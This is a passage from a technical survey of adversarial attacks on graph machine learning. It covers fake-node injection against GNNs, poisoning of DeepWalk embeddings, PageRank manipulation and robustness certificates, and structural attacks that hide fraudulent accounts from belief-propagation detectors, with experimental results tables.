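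On Cora, GraphTextack lowered the accuracy of one such model from 81.0% to 74.0% by adding 1% fake nodes, and to 62.0% by adding 5%. It did more damage than most of the twelve other attacks tested, but often only slightly more. A version of Nettack adapted to injection reached 62.6% in the same test, and WTGIA did slightly better than GraphTextack on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. The comparison doesn't show how much less damage attackers do when they can't choose feature vectors freely, because Ma, Trivedi and Koutra also made their version of TDGIA copy features from existing nodes.

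The search may test 1,500 candidates per fake node, or about 40,000 for the 27 fake papers that make up 1% of Cora. The practical objections to querying a live platform therefore apply here too.

### Would the links look plausible?

A moderator could read a fake text and check whether it fits what it links to. In *S-GAP*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge links in Cora this way. It rated a much larger share of the links added by existing attacks as implausible than of the original links. Li and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of choosing links and writing text in separate steps, each with its own criteria.

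This attack starts from a short brief for each target, which names a topic to keep and a foreign topic to introduce. The brief guides both the links and the text. A surrogate GNN measures how far confidence in the target's original class has dropped, and LLM agents revise the brief based on the result. The paper reports a success rate 7.02% higher on average than the strongest earlier attacks, with links that the LLM rated about as plausible as real ones. The attacker still needs the whole graph and the training labels, and an LLM's rating is only a proxy for a moderator's judgment.

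### Datasets and live platforms

None of these six studies attacked a model that a company was using. The insurance experiment used real claims, but Choi and colleagues added the fake ones to a stored copy of the network. In the KDD Cup data, TDGIA faced defenders who had prepared for attacks, but they had submitted their models beforehand and couldn't delete a suspicious paper or change their rules during the attack. The results show how models respond once fake nodes are in the graph, but not how many would get past a platform's registration checks, how long they would survive, or how much they would cost to create.

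The table therefore gives costs as the number of nodes, links or trials in the experiments.

| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Permitted action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TDGIA* | lower accuracy on all test nodes | graph, features, training labels | add nodes with any features in a range | 500 nodes with up to 88 links each on the KDD Cup data |
| Choi and colleagues | hide a gang's fraudulent nodes | graph, features, some labels | add nodes with any features in a range | up to 5% or 20% of the gang and its neighbours, but at least one node |
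| Lei and colleagues, WTGIA | lower accuracy on all test nodes | graph, texts, training labels; the operator's word list for full effect | add nodes with written text | an LLM and several corrections per text |
| Lyu and colleagues | mislead one chosen node | graph, texts, 10% of test labels | add nodes with written text and one link each | 5 to 20 nodes per target |
| Ma, Trivedi and Koutra | lower accuracy after retraining | graph, features, the model's probabilities | add nodes with copied features | 1% to 5% of all nodes, with up to 1,500 trials for each |

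## Can methods based on random walks be attacked in the same way?

An operator can also classify accounts without a GNN, by running random walks through the network and training a model on the accounts they visit. The random walks described earlier were instead used to approximate a GNN's gradients. As with a GNN, an attacker can mislead this model by adding or deleting a few links. Finding those links is harder, because the attacker can't differentiate the model directly.

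### DeepWalk: walks as sentences

Word2vec, a method from language processing, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until each one predicts the words nearby. DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applies this method to graphs by treating each node as a word and each random walk as a sentence. On a social network, a walk that moves to a random friend at every step might produce the sentence Ana, Ben, Carla, Ben, David. If nearby means within two steps, Ana occurs near Ben and Carla. Nodes that often occur near each other end up with similar vectors.

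The full set of vectors is an embedding of the graph, which DeepWalk computes without labels or node features. The operator can then train an ordinary classifier on the vectors of the labelled accounts, or use the vectors for link prediction, by finding pairs of strangers with similar vectors and suggesting that they become friends. Two related methods are node2vec, which biases the walks, and LINE, which learns from direct links and shared neighbours.

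Nettack's edits were chosen to mislead a simplified GCN, and they also misled DeepWalk. But Nettack relies on labels, and an attacker who wants to degrade an embedding for any later use needs an objective that doesn't use them.

An ordinary gradient attack can't be used here for two reasons. First, a sampled walk either follows a link or doesn't, so slightly increasing the link's weight leaves nearly every walk unchanged and gives no useful derivative. Second, the operator computes a new embedding after every change to the graph, which makes this a poisoning attack.

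### Replacing the walks with a matrix

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, got around both obstacles with a result that Qiu and colleagues had published in 2018. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk amounts to factorising a matrix that depends only on the graph and a few settings:

$$M = \frac{\text{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\right)D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A.$$

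The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a walker at node $i$ moves to node $j$ next, and $[P^r]_{ij}$ is the probability that it is at $j$ after $r$ steps. $T$ is the width of the window, $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees, and $b$ is the number of random nodes that training contrasts with each real neighbour. Apart from the factor $1/b$, $M_{ij}$ is how many times more often $i$ and $j$ occur together than they would by chance.

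DeepWalk in effect raises every entry below 1 to 1, takes logarithms, and approximates the resulting matrix $\hat{M}$ with $K$ numbers per node. The best approximation keeps the $K$ largest singular values of $\hat{M}$, which measure how much each of its patterns contributes. The error comes from the singular values left out:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sqrt{\sum_{p=K+1}^{N} \sigma_p^2}.$$

This formula contains no walks and no training because it already assumes the best possible embedding for the graph. The attacker only has to find the flips that maximize $\mathcal{L}$, which produces a graph that an embedding with $K$ numbers per node represents poorly.

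### Estimating how a flip moves the eigenvalues

Computing the singular values again for each of Cora-ML's 3.9 million possible flips would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore worked with the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and vectors $u$ that solve $Au = \lambda Du$. These are also the eigenvalues of $P$, and the sum $P + P^2 + \dots + P^T$ has eigenvalues $\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^T$, so one list covers walks of every length in the window. If the attacker flips the pair $(i,j)$, each eigenvalue moves by approximately

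$$\Delta\lambda = (1 - 2A_{ij})\left(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\right),$$

where $u$ is scaled so that $u^TDu = 1$. This takes constant time per eigenvalue, since it involves only two entries of $u$.

In a network of two groups of three friends, with one friendship connecting the groups, the second-largest eigenvalue of $P$ is 0.80, which is high because walks tend to stay within a group. The attacker could delete the connecting friendship, or add a second one between the groups that joins two people who are not part of the first.

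| Change | Estimated eigenvalue | True eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the connecting friendship | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Add a second connecting friendship | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Both estimates have the right direction but are noticeably off, because one link is a large part of such a small graph. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and Günnemann checked 5,000 random flips and found errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. With a window of five steps, the true changes in the example would move the sum of powers from 2.6 to either 5 or 1.3.

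The last step converts eigenvalues into a loss. Each singular value of the altered matrix $\left(\sum_r P^r\right)D^{-1}$ is at most

$$\tilde{\sigma}_p = \frac{1}{d_{\min}}\left|\sum_{r=1}^{T}(\lambda_p + \Delta\lambda_p)^r\right|,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the altered graph. The attack sorts these values in decreasing order and puts them into the formula for $\mathcal{L}$, multiplied by $\text{vol}(A)/(Tb)$ for the altered graph.

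The result is a surrogate for the real loss. It leaves out the logarithm, for which Bojchevski and Günnemann had no suitable theory, and it uses upper bounds, so a flip that raises it may not raise the real loss. The support for using it is therefore empirical. Over 20,000 candidate flips on Cora-ML, its correlation with the real loss was 0.90 when $K$ was 32. A gradient version of the attack, which keeps the logarithm and treats a flip as a tiny change in edge weight, had a correlation of only 0.11.

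To choose edges to add, the attack draws 20,000 random pairs of unlinked nodes, about 0.5% of the total. For deletions, it considers every edge except one per node, which it keeps so that no node loses all its links. It scores each candidate separately and takes the best $f$. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues during the attack did not help. For additions, it worked better to add several times $f$ random edges and then let the attack delete most of them.

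### Damage to classification and link prediction

The experiments used Cora-ML, a version of Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,668 links) and PolBlogs (1,222 blogs and about 16,700 links). Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk after each attack and classified the nodes with logistic regression. Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs lowered classification performance by more than 23%. On Cora-ML, the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the strongest of the simple rules, which included removing edges between well-connected nodes. The attack still did harm when a randomly chosen half of the nodes was off limits. The selected edges didn't stand out by their centrality or the degrees of their endpoints, so a simple filter on either couldn't identify them.

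Attacking one chosen node requires knowing how its vector changes, not just how good the embedding is overall. Bojchevski and Günnemann derived a similar estimate for the eigenvectors, then used a classifier trained on the clean embedding to predict which flips would do most to move the target out of its class. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, the attack caused 77.9% of the nodes in Cora-ML to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.6% for random flips. As with Nettack, the attack worked better on nodes with few links. The budget is even larger than Nettack's, so the changed links may justify some of the new classifications.

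To test whether the general attack transfers, the researchers removed the edges it selected and trained several other models on the remaining graph. The table gives the drop in F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, in percentage points. The first DeepWalk column shows results for the version that uses the matrix, and the second for the version that uses sampled walks.

| Network, edges removed | DeepWalk, matrix | DeepWalk, walks | node2vec | Label propagation | GCN |
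|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 250 (3.1%) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | 7.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | 9.7 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

The second column matters most for the method because it shows that an attack derived from the matrix also harms the model that learns from walks. The evidence for the GCN is weaker. On Cora-ML, it lost less when the attacker removed 500 edges than when the attacker removed 250. When a simple rule removed the most central edges instead, the GCN lost 6.3 points at 250 edges, almost twice as much as under the attack, but only 0.6 at 500. Fluctuations of that size suggest that the GCN's figures are quite noisy. More recently, *IGA-LWP* (2026) presented a gradient attack on models that predict the weights of links. It raised the prediction errors of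 DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN more than two comparison attacks did.

Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, but the survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) lists their attack as black-box. The usual white-box and black-box categories fit this attack poorly because DeepWalk's training uses no labels that an operator could keep secret. Anyone with the graph and the settings can compute nearly the same embedding. Full knowledge is therefore a much weaker assumption for the general attack than for a white-box attack on a GNN.

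### Differentiating at the optimum

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, started from the same factorisation but kept the gradient. They write the embedding problem as finding node vectors $X_i$ and context vectors $Y_j$ whose products $X_iY_j^T$ come as close as possible to the entries $Z_{ij}$ of the logarithmic matrix. At the best solution, the derivative of the squared error is zero, which gives an optimality condition for each node:

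$$\sum_j \left(Z_{ij} - X_iY_j^T\right)Y_j = 0.$$

If $Z_{ij}$ changes slightly, $X_i$ has to change as well for the condition to hold. With the context vectors fixed, this gives

$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}} = \left(\sum_{j'} Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^T\right)^{-1}Y_j.$$

The chain rule then links the attacker's loss to the vectors, the vectors to $Z$, and $Z$ to the adjacency matrix. Unlike Metattack, which backpropagates through every training step, this method needs only the end point of training. The trade-off is some inaccuracy, because Sun and colleagues also treat the degrees and the volume as constants, although every edge flip changes them.

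The rest closely follows the attacks on GNNs. The attacker adjusts fractional edge values with projected gradient descent, then adds the absent edges with the highest values or deletes the existing edges with the lowest. Absent edges start at 0.001 because they would receive no gradient at exactly zero.

Sun and colleagues tried to worsen link prediction on a test set with equal numbers of real links and unlinked pairs. The attacker knows these pairs but may not alter them. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every real link above every unlinked pair and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

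| Network, model | Clean | 25 edges added | 100 added | 300 added | 300 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.666 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.601 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

After Sun and colleagues' attack added 300 edges to Cora, DeepWalk ranked the test pairs no better than chance, whereas 300 random additions left its score at 0.922. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on link prediction flipped about 12.5% of the edges in Cora-ML and lowered performance by almost 10%, with deletions doing more harm than additions. The results may differ because the two studies used different versions of Cora and different test sets. Another possible reason is that Sun and colleagues adjust all the edges together, while Bojchevski and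 Günnemann score each flip separately.

To make two nodes look similar, the attack linked each to the other's neighbours. A rule that links the two targets to nodes with high personalised PageRank did about as well, without any gradient through the embedding. The attack was also used to reduce overall performance on a network of 1,000 authors from machine learning and computer security. Of the first 40 links it added, 39 connected the two fields, although only 3.6% of the original links did. Deleting five links between other authors lowered the similarity of two Stanford professors, one from each field, from 0.67 to 0.37.

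### Adding labels

If links between communities do so much damage, an attacker who knows the communities might not need to analyse the embedding at all. Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, tested this idea. For every node, their attack computes the share of neighbours with the same label, $s_v/d_v$, and scores a graph by

$$\theta(A) = \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v}{d_v}\right)^2}.$$

The search tries each candidate edge flip separately and keeps those that lower $\theta$ most. For example, if a node has four neighbours, all from its own class, adding a neighbour from another class lowers its share of same-class neighbours from 1 to 0.8. The search requires every node's label but no eigenvalues, gradients or embedding.

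The next table gives F1 scores on Cora-ML after 1,000 flips, about 12.5% of the edges. The "no labels" columns give Gupta and Chakraborty's results for Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack. Before any attack, all scores were between 0.74 and 0.81.

| Model | Added, random | Added, no labels | Added, VIKING | Removed, random | Removed, no labels | Removed, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, walks | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
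| node2vec | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| LINE | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GCN | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Labels helped the attacker choose edges to add, but mostly not edges to remove. When the attacker could only remove edges, the attack without labels did more damage to all three embedding methods than the attack with labels. When the attacker could only add edges, the attack without labels did less damage than random additions. This is not very surprising, because Cora-ML has seven classes, so a random new edge usually joins nodes from different classes.

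Gupta and Chakraborty also tested a version in which the attacker knows 10% of the labels and predicts the rest from a DeepWalk embedding, and they report similar results. They call the method black-box because it doesn't require knowing which embedding the operator uses, but it uses labels, which makes it grey-box in this report's terms. On artificial networks with communities, link prediction from DeepWalk vectors improved after every poisoning method they tried, including their own.

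### How links move PageRank

PageRank scores each web page by how often a random surfer visits it. With probability $\alpha$, typically 0.85, the surfer follows a random link from the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page drawn from a fixed distribution. People had good reason to manipulate these scores long before anyone attacked a GNN. The mathematics is also simpler than for GNNs because there is nothing to train.

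A new link to a page always raises that page's score, if nothing else changes. Site owners can't usually add links to other people's pages, though they can buy them, trade them or create pages of their own to link from. De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, studied the links owners do control, those that start from their own pages. For a site $\mathcal{S}$, let $v_j$ be the expected number of visits to the site before the next jump when the surfer starts at page $j$. If page $i$ changes its links, the site's total score changes by exactly

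$$\Delta\pi_{\mathcal{S}} = \alpha\,\pi_i\,\frac{\delta^Tv}{1 - \alpha\,\delta^T(I - \alpha P)^{-1}e_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the old score of page $i$, $\delta$ is the change in row $i$ of $P$, and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 for page $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The denominator is always positive, so the score rises exactly when $\delta^Tv > 0$, meaning that the average $v$ over the page's new set of links is higher than over the old set.

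Suppose page A links only to C, B and C each link to A, and jumps to all three pages are equally likely. No page links to B, so B has the minimum score of 0.05, while A has 0.486. A then adds a link to B. For the site consisting of B alone, $v_B = 1$ and $v_C = 0$, so $\delta^Tv = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The denominator is 1 in this case, so B gains $0.85 \times 0.486 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.207$, which multiplies its score by about five.

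This formula is exact because a web link has a direction, so changing one affects only one row of $P$. Changing a friendship affects two rows, so the calculation must be done twice. De Kerchove and colleagues also found the best structure for a whole site whose pages must all lead, directly or indirectly, to the rest of the web. The pages form a chain, each with links back to all the earlier pages, and only the last one links out. They note that PageRank scores barely change when unimportant pages change their links, but that the ranking, which is what site owners care about, can still change dramatically after small changes in links.

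Attackers can also exploit sampling. Instead of solving for PageRank, an operator can estimate it by storing random walks from every node and counting how many pass through each page. *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics* (2026) considers an adversary who can make the operator resample different walks at different times. A page's estimated score can then be well above its true score at any single moment. The paper proves that after $T$ updates the estimate is at most the page's highest true score so far times a factor that grows with $\log T$.

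### Certificates for personalised PageRank

Personalised PageRank always sends the surfer back to the same node $t$, so it measures how much of the surfer's time the other nodes receive when every walk restarts at $t$. Some classifiers use these shares as weights. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, studied one in which a neural network first scores each node from its own features, giving $H_{vc}$ for node $v$ and class $c$. The margin of class $y$ over class $c$ at node $t$ is then

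$$m(t) = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,(H_{vy} - H_{vc}),$$

where $\pi_t(v)$ is the share of time spent at $v$. The graph affects this margin only through the walk, and the margin is linear in the shares. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the graph can make the margin negative for any rival class.

Proving this looks hopeless at first, because $n$ links under the attacker's control can form $2^n$ graphs. Bojchevski and Günnemann treat the attack as a decision problem in which a walker collects a reward $r_v = H_{vc} - H_{vy}$ at each node, and the attacker decides which links leave each node:

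1. Compute the expected reward from each starting node, $x = (I - \alpha P)^{-1}r$.
2. At each node, compare $x_j$ for every link the attacker controls with the average of $x$ over the node's current links. Adding a link with a value above the average helps the attacker, as does deleting one with a value below it.
3. Make the most useful flips, up to the limit for that node, and return to step 1 until nothing changes.

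The comparison in step 2 is the condition de Kerchove and colleagues had found for web pages. If each node has its own limit and the total has none, this procedure finds the best possible attack. A node whose worst margin is positive is therefore certainly safe, and for any other node the procedure has found an attack that works. The procedure took a few seconds when the attacker controlled 10,000 links.

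A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann solve a relaxed version that can only overestimate what the attacker can do. If the attacker can't make the margin negative even in this version, the node is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

In the experiments, more nodes were certifiably safe when attackers could only delete links, and when most nodes within two links shared the target's class. Lowering $\alpha$, which keeps walks closer to their starting nodes, made more nodes certifiably safe and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training the model to keep its worst-case margins large increased the share of certified nodes by up to about 13%.

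These guarantees depend on the permitted changes. The limit on changes for a node with $d$ links was $\max(d - 11 + s, 0)$. At $s = 6$, a node with five or fewer links keeps all of them, and at $s = 10$, a node with two links can have only one changed. The experiments also barred changes to a set of links that holds the graph together. Nettack's budget of degree plus two is much larger, so the certified shares can't be compared with its success rates. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extended the method to attacks in which adding and deleting a link count differently toward the limit, which would suit a platform where outsiders can make new friends but can't easily remove other people's.

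A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, even when the altered links ought to change it. It covers label propagation and other models that are linear in personalised PageRank, but not the standard GCN, whose ReLU makes it nonlinear. Because the certificate holds $H$ fixed, it does not protect against poisoning, which all the attacks on DeepWalk use.

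## Can belief propagation be attacked?

Belief propagation classifies nodes by having them exchange evidence about their labels. On a social network, the evidence starts at accounts the operator's staff have labelled and spreads from friend to friend. Wang and Gong (2019) note in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* that companies have used such methods to detect malware and fraudulent accounts. They showed that an attacker can defeat such a detector by changing about twenty links per account.

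Each node $s$ keeps a belief $b_s(i)$, its estimated probability of belonging to class $i$, and sends each neighbour $t$ a message $m_{s \to t}(i)$ for every class. Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues (2014), in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation*, write these as

$$b_s(i) \propto e_s(i)\prod_{v \in N(s)} m_{v \to s}(i), \qquad m_{s \to t}(i) = \sum_j e_s(j)\,H(j,i)\prod_{v \in N(s),\, v \neq t} m_{v \to s}(j).$$

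Here $e_s$ is what the operator believes about $s$ before looking at its links, and $N(s)$ is the set of its neighbours. The table $H$ gives how strongly a node's class indicates its neighbour's class. Linked nodes need not tend to share a class. On an auction site, for example, fraudsters trade mostly with accomplices, who build up good reputations by trading with honest people and never trade with each other.

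Suppose linked accounts share a label with probability 55%. An unlabeled account has one friend, a known fraudster, whose message is 0.55 for "fraudulent" and 0.45 for "honest". The account is therefore fraudulent with probability 55%. If its owner befriends a known honest user, the two messages cancel and the probability falls to 50%. A second honest friend lowers it to 45%.

### Evidence that travels in circles

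The message to $t$ leaves out whatever $t$ sent, so a node's evidence doesn't come straight back to it. On a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes, each piece of evidence therefore counts only once, and the final beliefs are exactly right. But if Ana, Ben and Carla are all friends with each other, Ana's evidence reaches Ben, passes to Carla, and returns to Ana as if it were new. The beliefs may then become too confident or never settle.

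*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) compared the method's results with exact probabilities on four kinds of network. The beliefs often converged, and when they did, they were close to the exact values. On QMR, one of the two real-world networks, the beliefs oscillated and had no obvious relationship to the correct answer. Simple ways of stopping the oscillation gave wrong results.

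For two classes, *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation* (2012) proves that the messages settle on a single answer if, at every node, the strengths of all links but one add up to less than 1. A link in the 55% example has a strength of 0.1, so the messages are guaranteed to settle if no account has more than ten friends. The paper also gives a less restrictive condition, but the messages may still settle in a network that meets neither condition.

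### The linearised form

Gatterbauer and colleagues replaced the products with sums. They measured each belief and message by its distance from a neutral value and assumed that these distances are small. Their equation includes a term that cancels the echo of a node's own evidence, but for weak links this term is small enough to drop. With two classes, one score per node is then sufficient, and the equation takes the form that Wang and Gong attacked:

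$$p = q + (A \odot W)\,p.$$

The prior score $q_u$ is $\theta$ for a known fraudster, $-\theta$ for a known honest account, and 0 for everyone else. Every entry of $W$ is the same weight $w$, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, so only linked pairs keep the weight. Each node's score is its prior plus $w$ times the sum of its neighbours' scores. The operator recomputes the scores this way until they settle, then classifies every account with a score below zero as honest. Wang and Gong call this method LinLBP.

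With $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, the account from the example has these scores:

| Known friends | Equation for the score | Score | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fraudster | $p = 0.1(1 + 0.1p)$ | +0.101 | fraudulent |
| one fraudster, one honest | $p = 0.1(0 + 0.2p)$ | 0 | fraudulent |
| one fraudster, two honest | $p = 0.1(-1 + 0.3p)$ | −0.103 | honest |

The terms with $p$ on the right are the echo, which adds only a few thousandths. One honest friend isn't enough because the score would be exactly zero, and it has to be below zero.

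LinLBP adds up neighbours' scores instead of averaging them, so a new friend shifts an account's score by about the same amount no matter how many friends the account already has. But an account with nineteen known fraudsters as friends still needs about twenty known honest friends to offset them.

Linearising belief propagation makes it much faster. On one graph, Gatterbauer and colleagues' linearised version took 4 seconds, while the standard version took 40 minutes, and the labels agreed in more than 99.9% of cases. Linearising also gives an exact test for convergence, which *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020) states in terms of the spectral radii of the link table and the graph. LinLBP converges only if $w$ times the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is less than 1. That eigenvalue is at least the average degree and at least the square root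 of the highest degree. With $w = 0.01$, one account with 10,000 links is therefore enough to stop the scores from converging.

### A price for every edge

Wang and Gong's attacker controls some fraudulent accounts and wants LinLBP to classify a chosen set of them, the targets, as honest. LinLBP has no weights to train, and the operator recomputes the scores on the altered graph, so the distinction between evasion and poisoning hardly matters.

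The threat model separately specifies whether the attacker knows the parameters $\theta$ and $w$, whether they know which accounts the operator has labelled, and whether they know the whole graph or only part of it. In every case, the attacker knows their own accounts and the links among them.

Earlier budgets counted every edge equally, but here each pair of nodes has its own cost $C_{uv}$. Wang and Gong tested three schemes:

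- **Equal.** Every change costs 1.
- **Uniform.** The cost of each change is drawn at random between 1 and 10.
- **Categorical.** Changing a link between two fraudulent accounts costs 1. A link to an honest account that the attacker has already compromised costs 10, and a link to any other honest account costs 100.

The categorical scheme best matches what an outsider faces on a social network, although the figures are arbitrary. The attacker has compromised 100 honest accounts, which Wang and Gong picked at random.

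Let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker adds or removes the link between $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the cheapest set of changes that clears every target:

$$\min_B \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}C_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR} = 1,\quad B_{uv} \in \{0,1\},\quad \sum_v B_{uv} \le K.$$

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of targets that the detector classifies as honest, and $K$ is the largest number of links that may change at any one node. Solving this problem exactly is impractical because it has one yes-or-no variable for every pair of nodes and the FNR changes in jumps.

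Wang and Gong therefore considered only links that touch a target, and let each $B_{uv}$ take any value from 0 to 1. They also penalized the targets' scores instead of requiring every target to escape. The new objective is the total cost plus $\lambda \sum_{u \in \mathcal{T}} p_u$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of targets, $p_u$ is the score of target $u$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

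One difficulty remains, since any change to the graph can affect every score. The attack deals with this by alternating between scores and edges:

1. Update all the scores once, using the graph as altered so far.
2. Hold the scores fixed and take four steps of projected gradient descent on each target's links. The derivative for a pair $(u,v)$ is $C_{uv} + \lambda w p_v$ if the two are unlinked and $C_{uv} - \lambda w p_v$ if they are linked, with half the cost when both are targets.
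3. Change the links whose values exceed 0.5, up to $K$ per target. Change a link between two targets only if the calculation for each of them selects it.

The attack stops when the false-negative rate no longer changes, or after ten rounds.

Descent raises a variable only if its derivative in step 2 is negative, so the attack links a target only to accounts whose scores are below $-C_{uv}/(\lambda w)$. Under categorical costs, Wang and Gong set $\lambda = 10{,}000$, and the detector used $w = 0.01$. The attack then links a target to a compromised account only if that account's score is below −0.1, and to any other honest account only if its score is below −1, which is twice the prior of a known honest user in these experiments.

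The penalty keeps rewarding the attack for lowering the scores of targets that have already escaped. With 100 targets and $K = 20$, the attack could change up to 2,000 links, and it changed at least 1,705 in every main test. The costs in the experiments therefore come from attacks that used most of the allowance, and a lower-cost attack might have cleared as many accounts.

Wang and Gong give no bound on how far their rounded solution is from the best one. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (2020) proves such a bound for a related problem, in which an algorithm relaxes and then rounds the choice of edges to delete.

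### From Facebook to 21 million Twitter users

The experiments used four networks:

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 88,234 | 44 |
| Enron email addresses | 33,696 | 180,811 | 11 |
| Epinions reviewers | 75,877 | 811,478 | 21 |
| Twitter users | 21,297,772 | 265,025,545 | 25 |

The first three contain no known fraudsters, so Wang and Gong treated every node in them as honest, copied the whole network to serve as the fraudulent accounts, and added 10,000 random links between the two halves. They gave the detector the labels of 100 nodes from each half.

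For the Twitter network, Wang and Gong based the labels on real account status, treating 145,183 suspended accounts as fraudulent and 2.6 million active accounts as honest. The detector used 3,000 labels of each kind.

The table gives the false-negative rate for 100 targets that form a connected group, when the attacker knows everything. Without an attack, the detector caught every target. The simple rule removes a target's links to other fraudulent accounts and uses the rest of its 20 changes to link the target to random honest accounts.

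| Network | Random changes | Simple rule | Equal cost | Uniform cost | Categorical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2% | 43% | 94% | 94% | 68% |
| Enron | 3% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Epinions | 2% | 63% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| Twitter | 2% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 85% |

Uniform costs hardly hindered the attacker. On Facebook, the attack's changes had an average cost of about 1.1, compared with 5.5 across all possible changes, because each target had thousands of possible partners and some had low costs. Categorical costs made more difference, mainly on Facebook, where the false-negative rate for random rather than connected targets was 78% with equal costs and 60% with categorical costs.

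Wang and Gong attribute Facebook's resistance to its high average degree, since twenty changes alter less than half of a typical user's links. But on Enron, twenty is nearly twice the average degree. As with the generous budgets discussed earlier, that many changes may alter which label the links support.

Many sets of links work about equally well for the attacker. On Enron, the attack changed 2,000 links under equal costs and 1,764 under categorical costs, and the two sets had no link in common. Blocking one set would therefore not have protected the network.

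The attack also harms honest users, because a link passes evidence both ways. On Epinions, the share of honest reviewers classed as fraudulent rose from 0% to 10%, or about 7,600 people, after the attacker changed 2,000 links. On Facebook it rose from 1% to 11%. An operator might notice so many wrongful flags before noticing the undetected fraudsters.

Wang and Gong report no such figure for Twitter, which makes the result there harder to judge. The detector caught all the targets before the attack, but a detector that flagged every account would also have caught them.

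### Attacking with less knowledge

Wang and Gong then removed the attacker's knowledge piece by piece, with connected targets and equal costs. These are the results on Epinions, where full knowledge gave a false-negative rate of 99%:

- **Unknown parameters.** The attack worked about equally well with any value of $\theta$. This is to be expected, because multiplying every prior by the same number multiplies every score by it and leaves the signs alone. The weight mattered more, but the rate was still 88% when the attacker guessed 0.5 instead of the true 0.01.
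- **Unknown labels.** The attacker labels some of their own accounts as fraudulent and some others as honest. As this substitute set grew, the rate climbed to its level under full knowledge.
- **A partial graph.** The attacker sees their own accounts and a connected piece of the honest network, as if they had crawled it from one starting user. Seeing 20% of the honest accounts was enough to come close to the result with the complete graph.

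The wrong weight is an especially severe test because, with $w = 0.5$ and an average degree of 21, the attacker's own scores would grow without limit if the calculation continued. But the attack runs for at most ten rounds and depends mainly on identifying which accounts have strongly negative scores.

The attack showed similar patterns when the attacker lacked all three kinds of knowledge at once. Such an attacker uses neither the operator's labels nor the detector's outputs, so the attack is black-box and query-free. Labeling accounts as honest is easier in the artificial networks than it would be in practice, because the attacker owns every fraudulent account and all the others are honest. On a real platform, some of the accounts that the attacker labels as honest would belong to other fraudsters.

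An attacker may also want to leave existing links alone. In *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) add fake nodes and use gradients to choose links for those nodes only. They report false-negative rates of up to 100% for both the fake nodes and the targets.

### Transfer to other detectors

Wang and Gong also ran other classifiers on the graphs they had altered to fool LinLBP. They compared the results with those of Nettack, which uses a simplified GCN to choose which links to change. Each attack could change 20 links per target. The table gives false-negative rates on Facebook for connected targets. JWP resembles LinLBP but learns a separate weight for each link.

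| Detector | No attack | Nettack | Wang and Gong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0% | 22% | 94% |
| JWP | 0% | 13% | 93% |
| Standard belief propagation | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Random walks | 3% | 33% | 92% |
| LINE | 1% | 58% | 85% |
| GCN | 5% | 64% | 54% |

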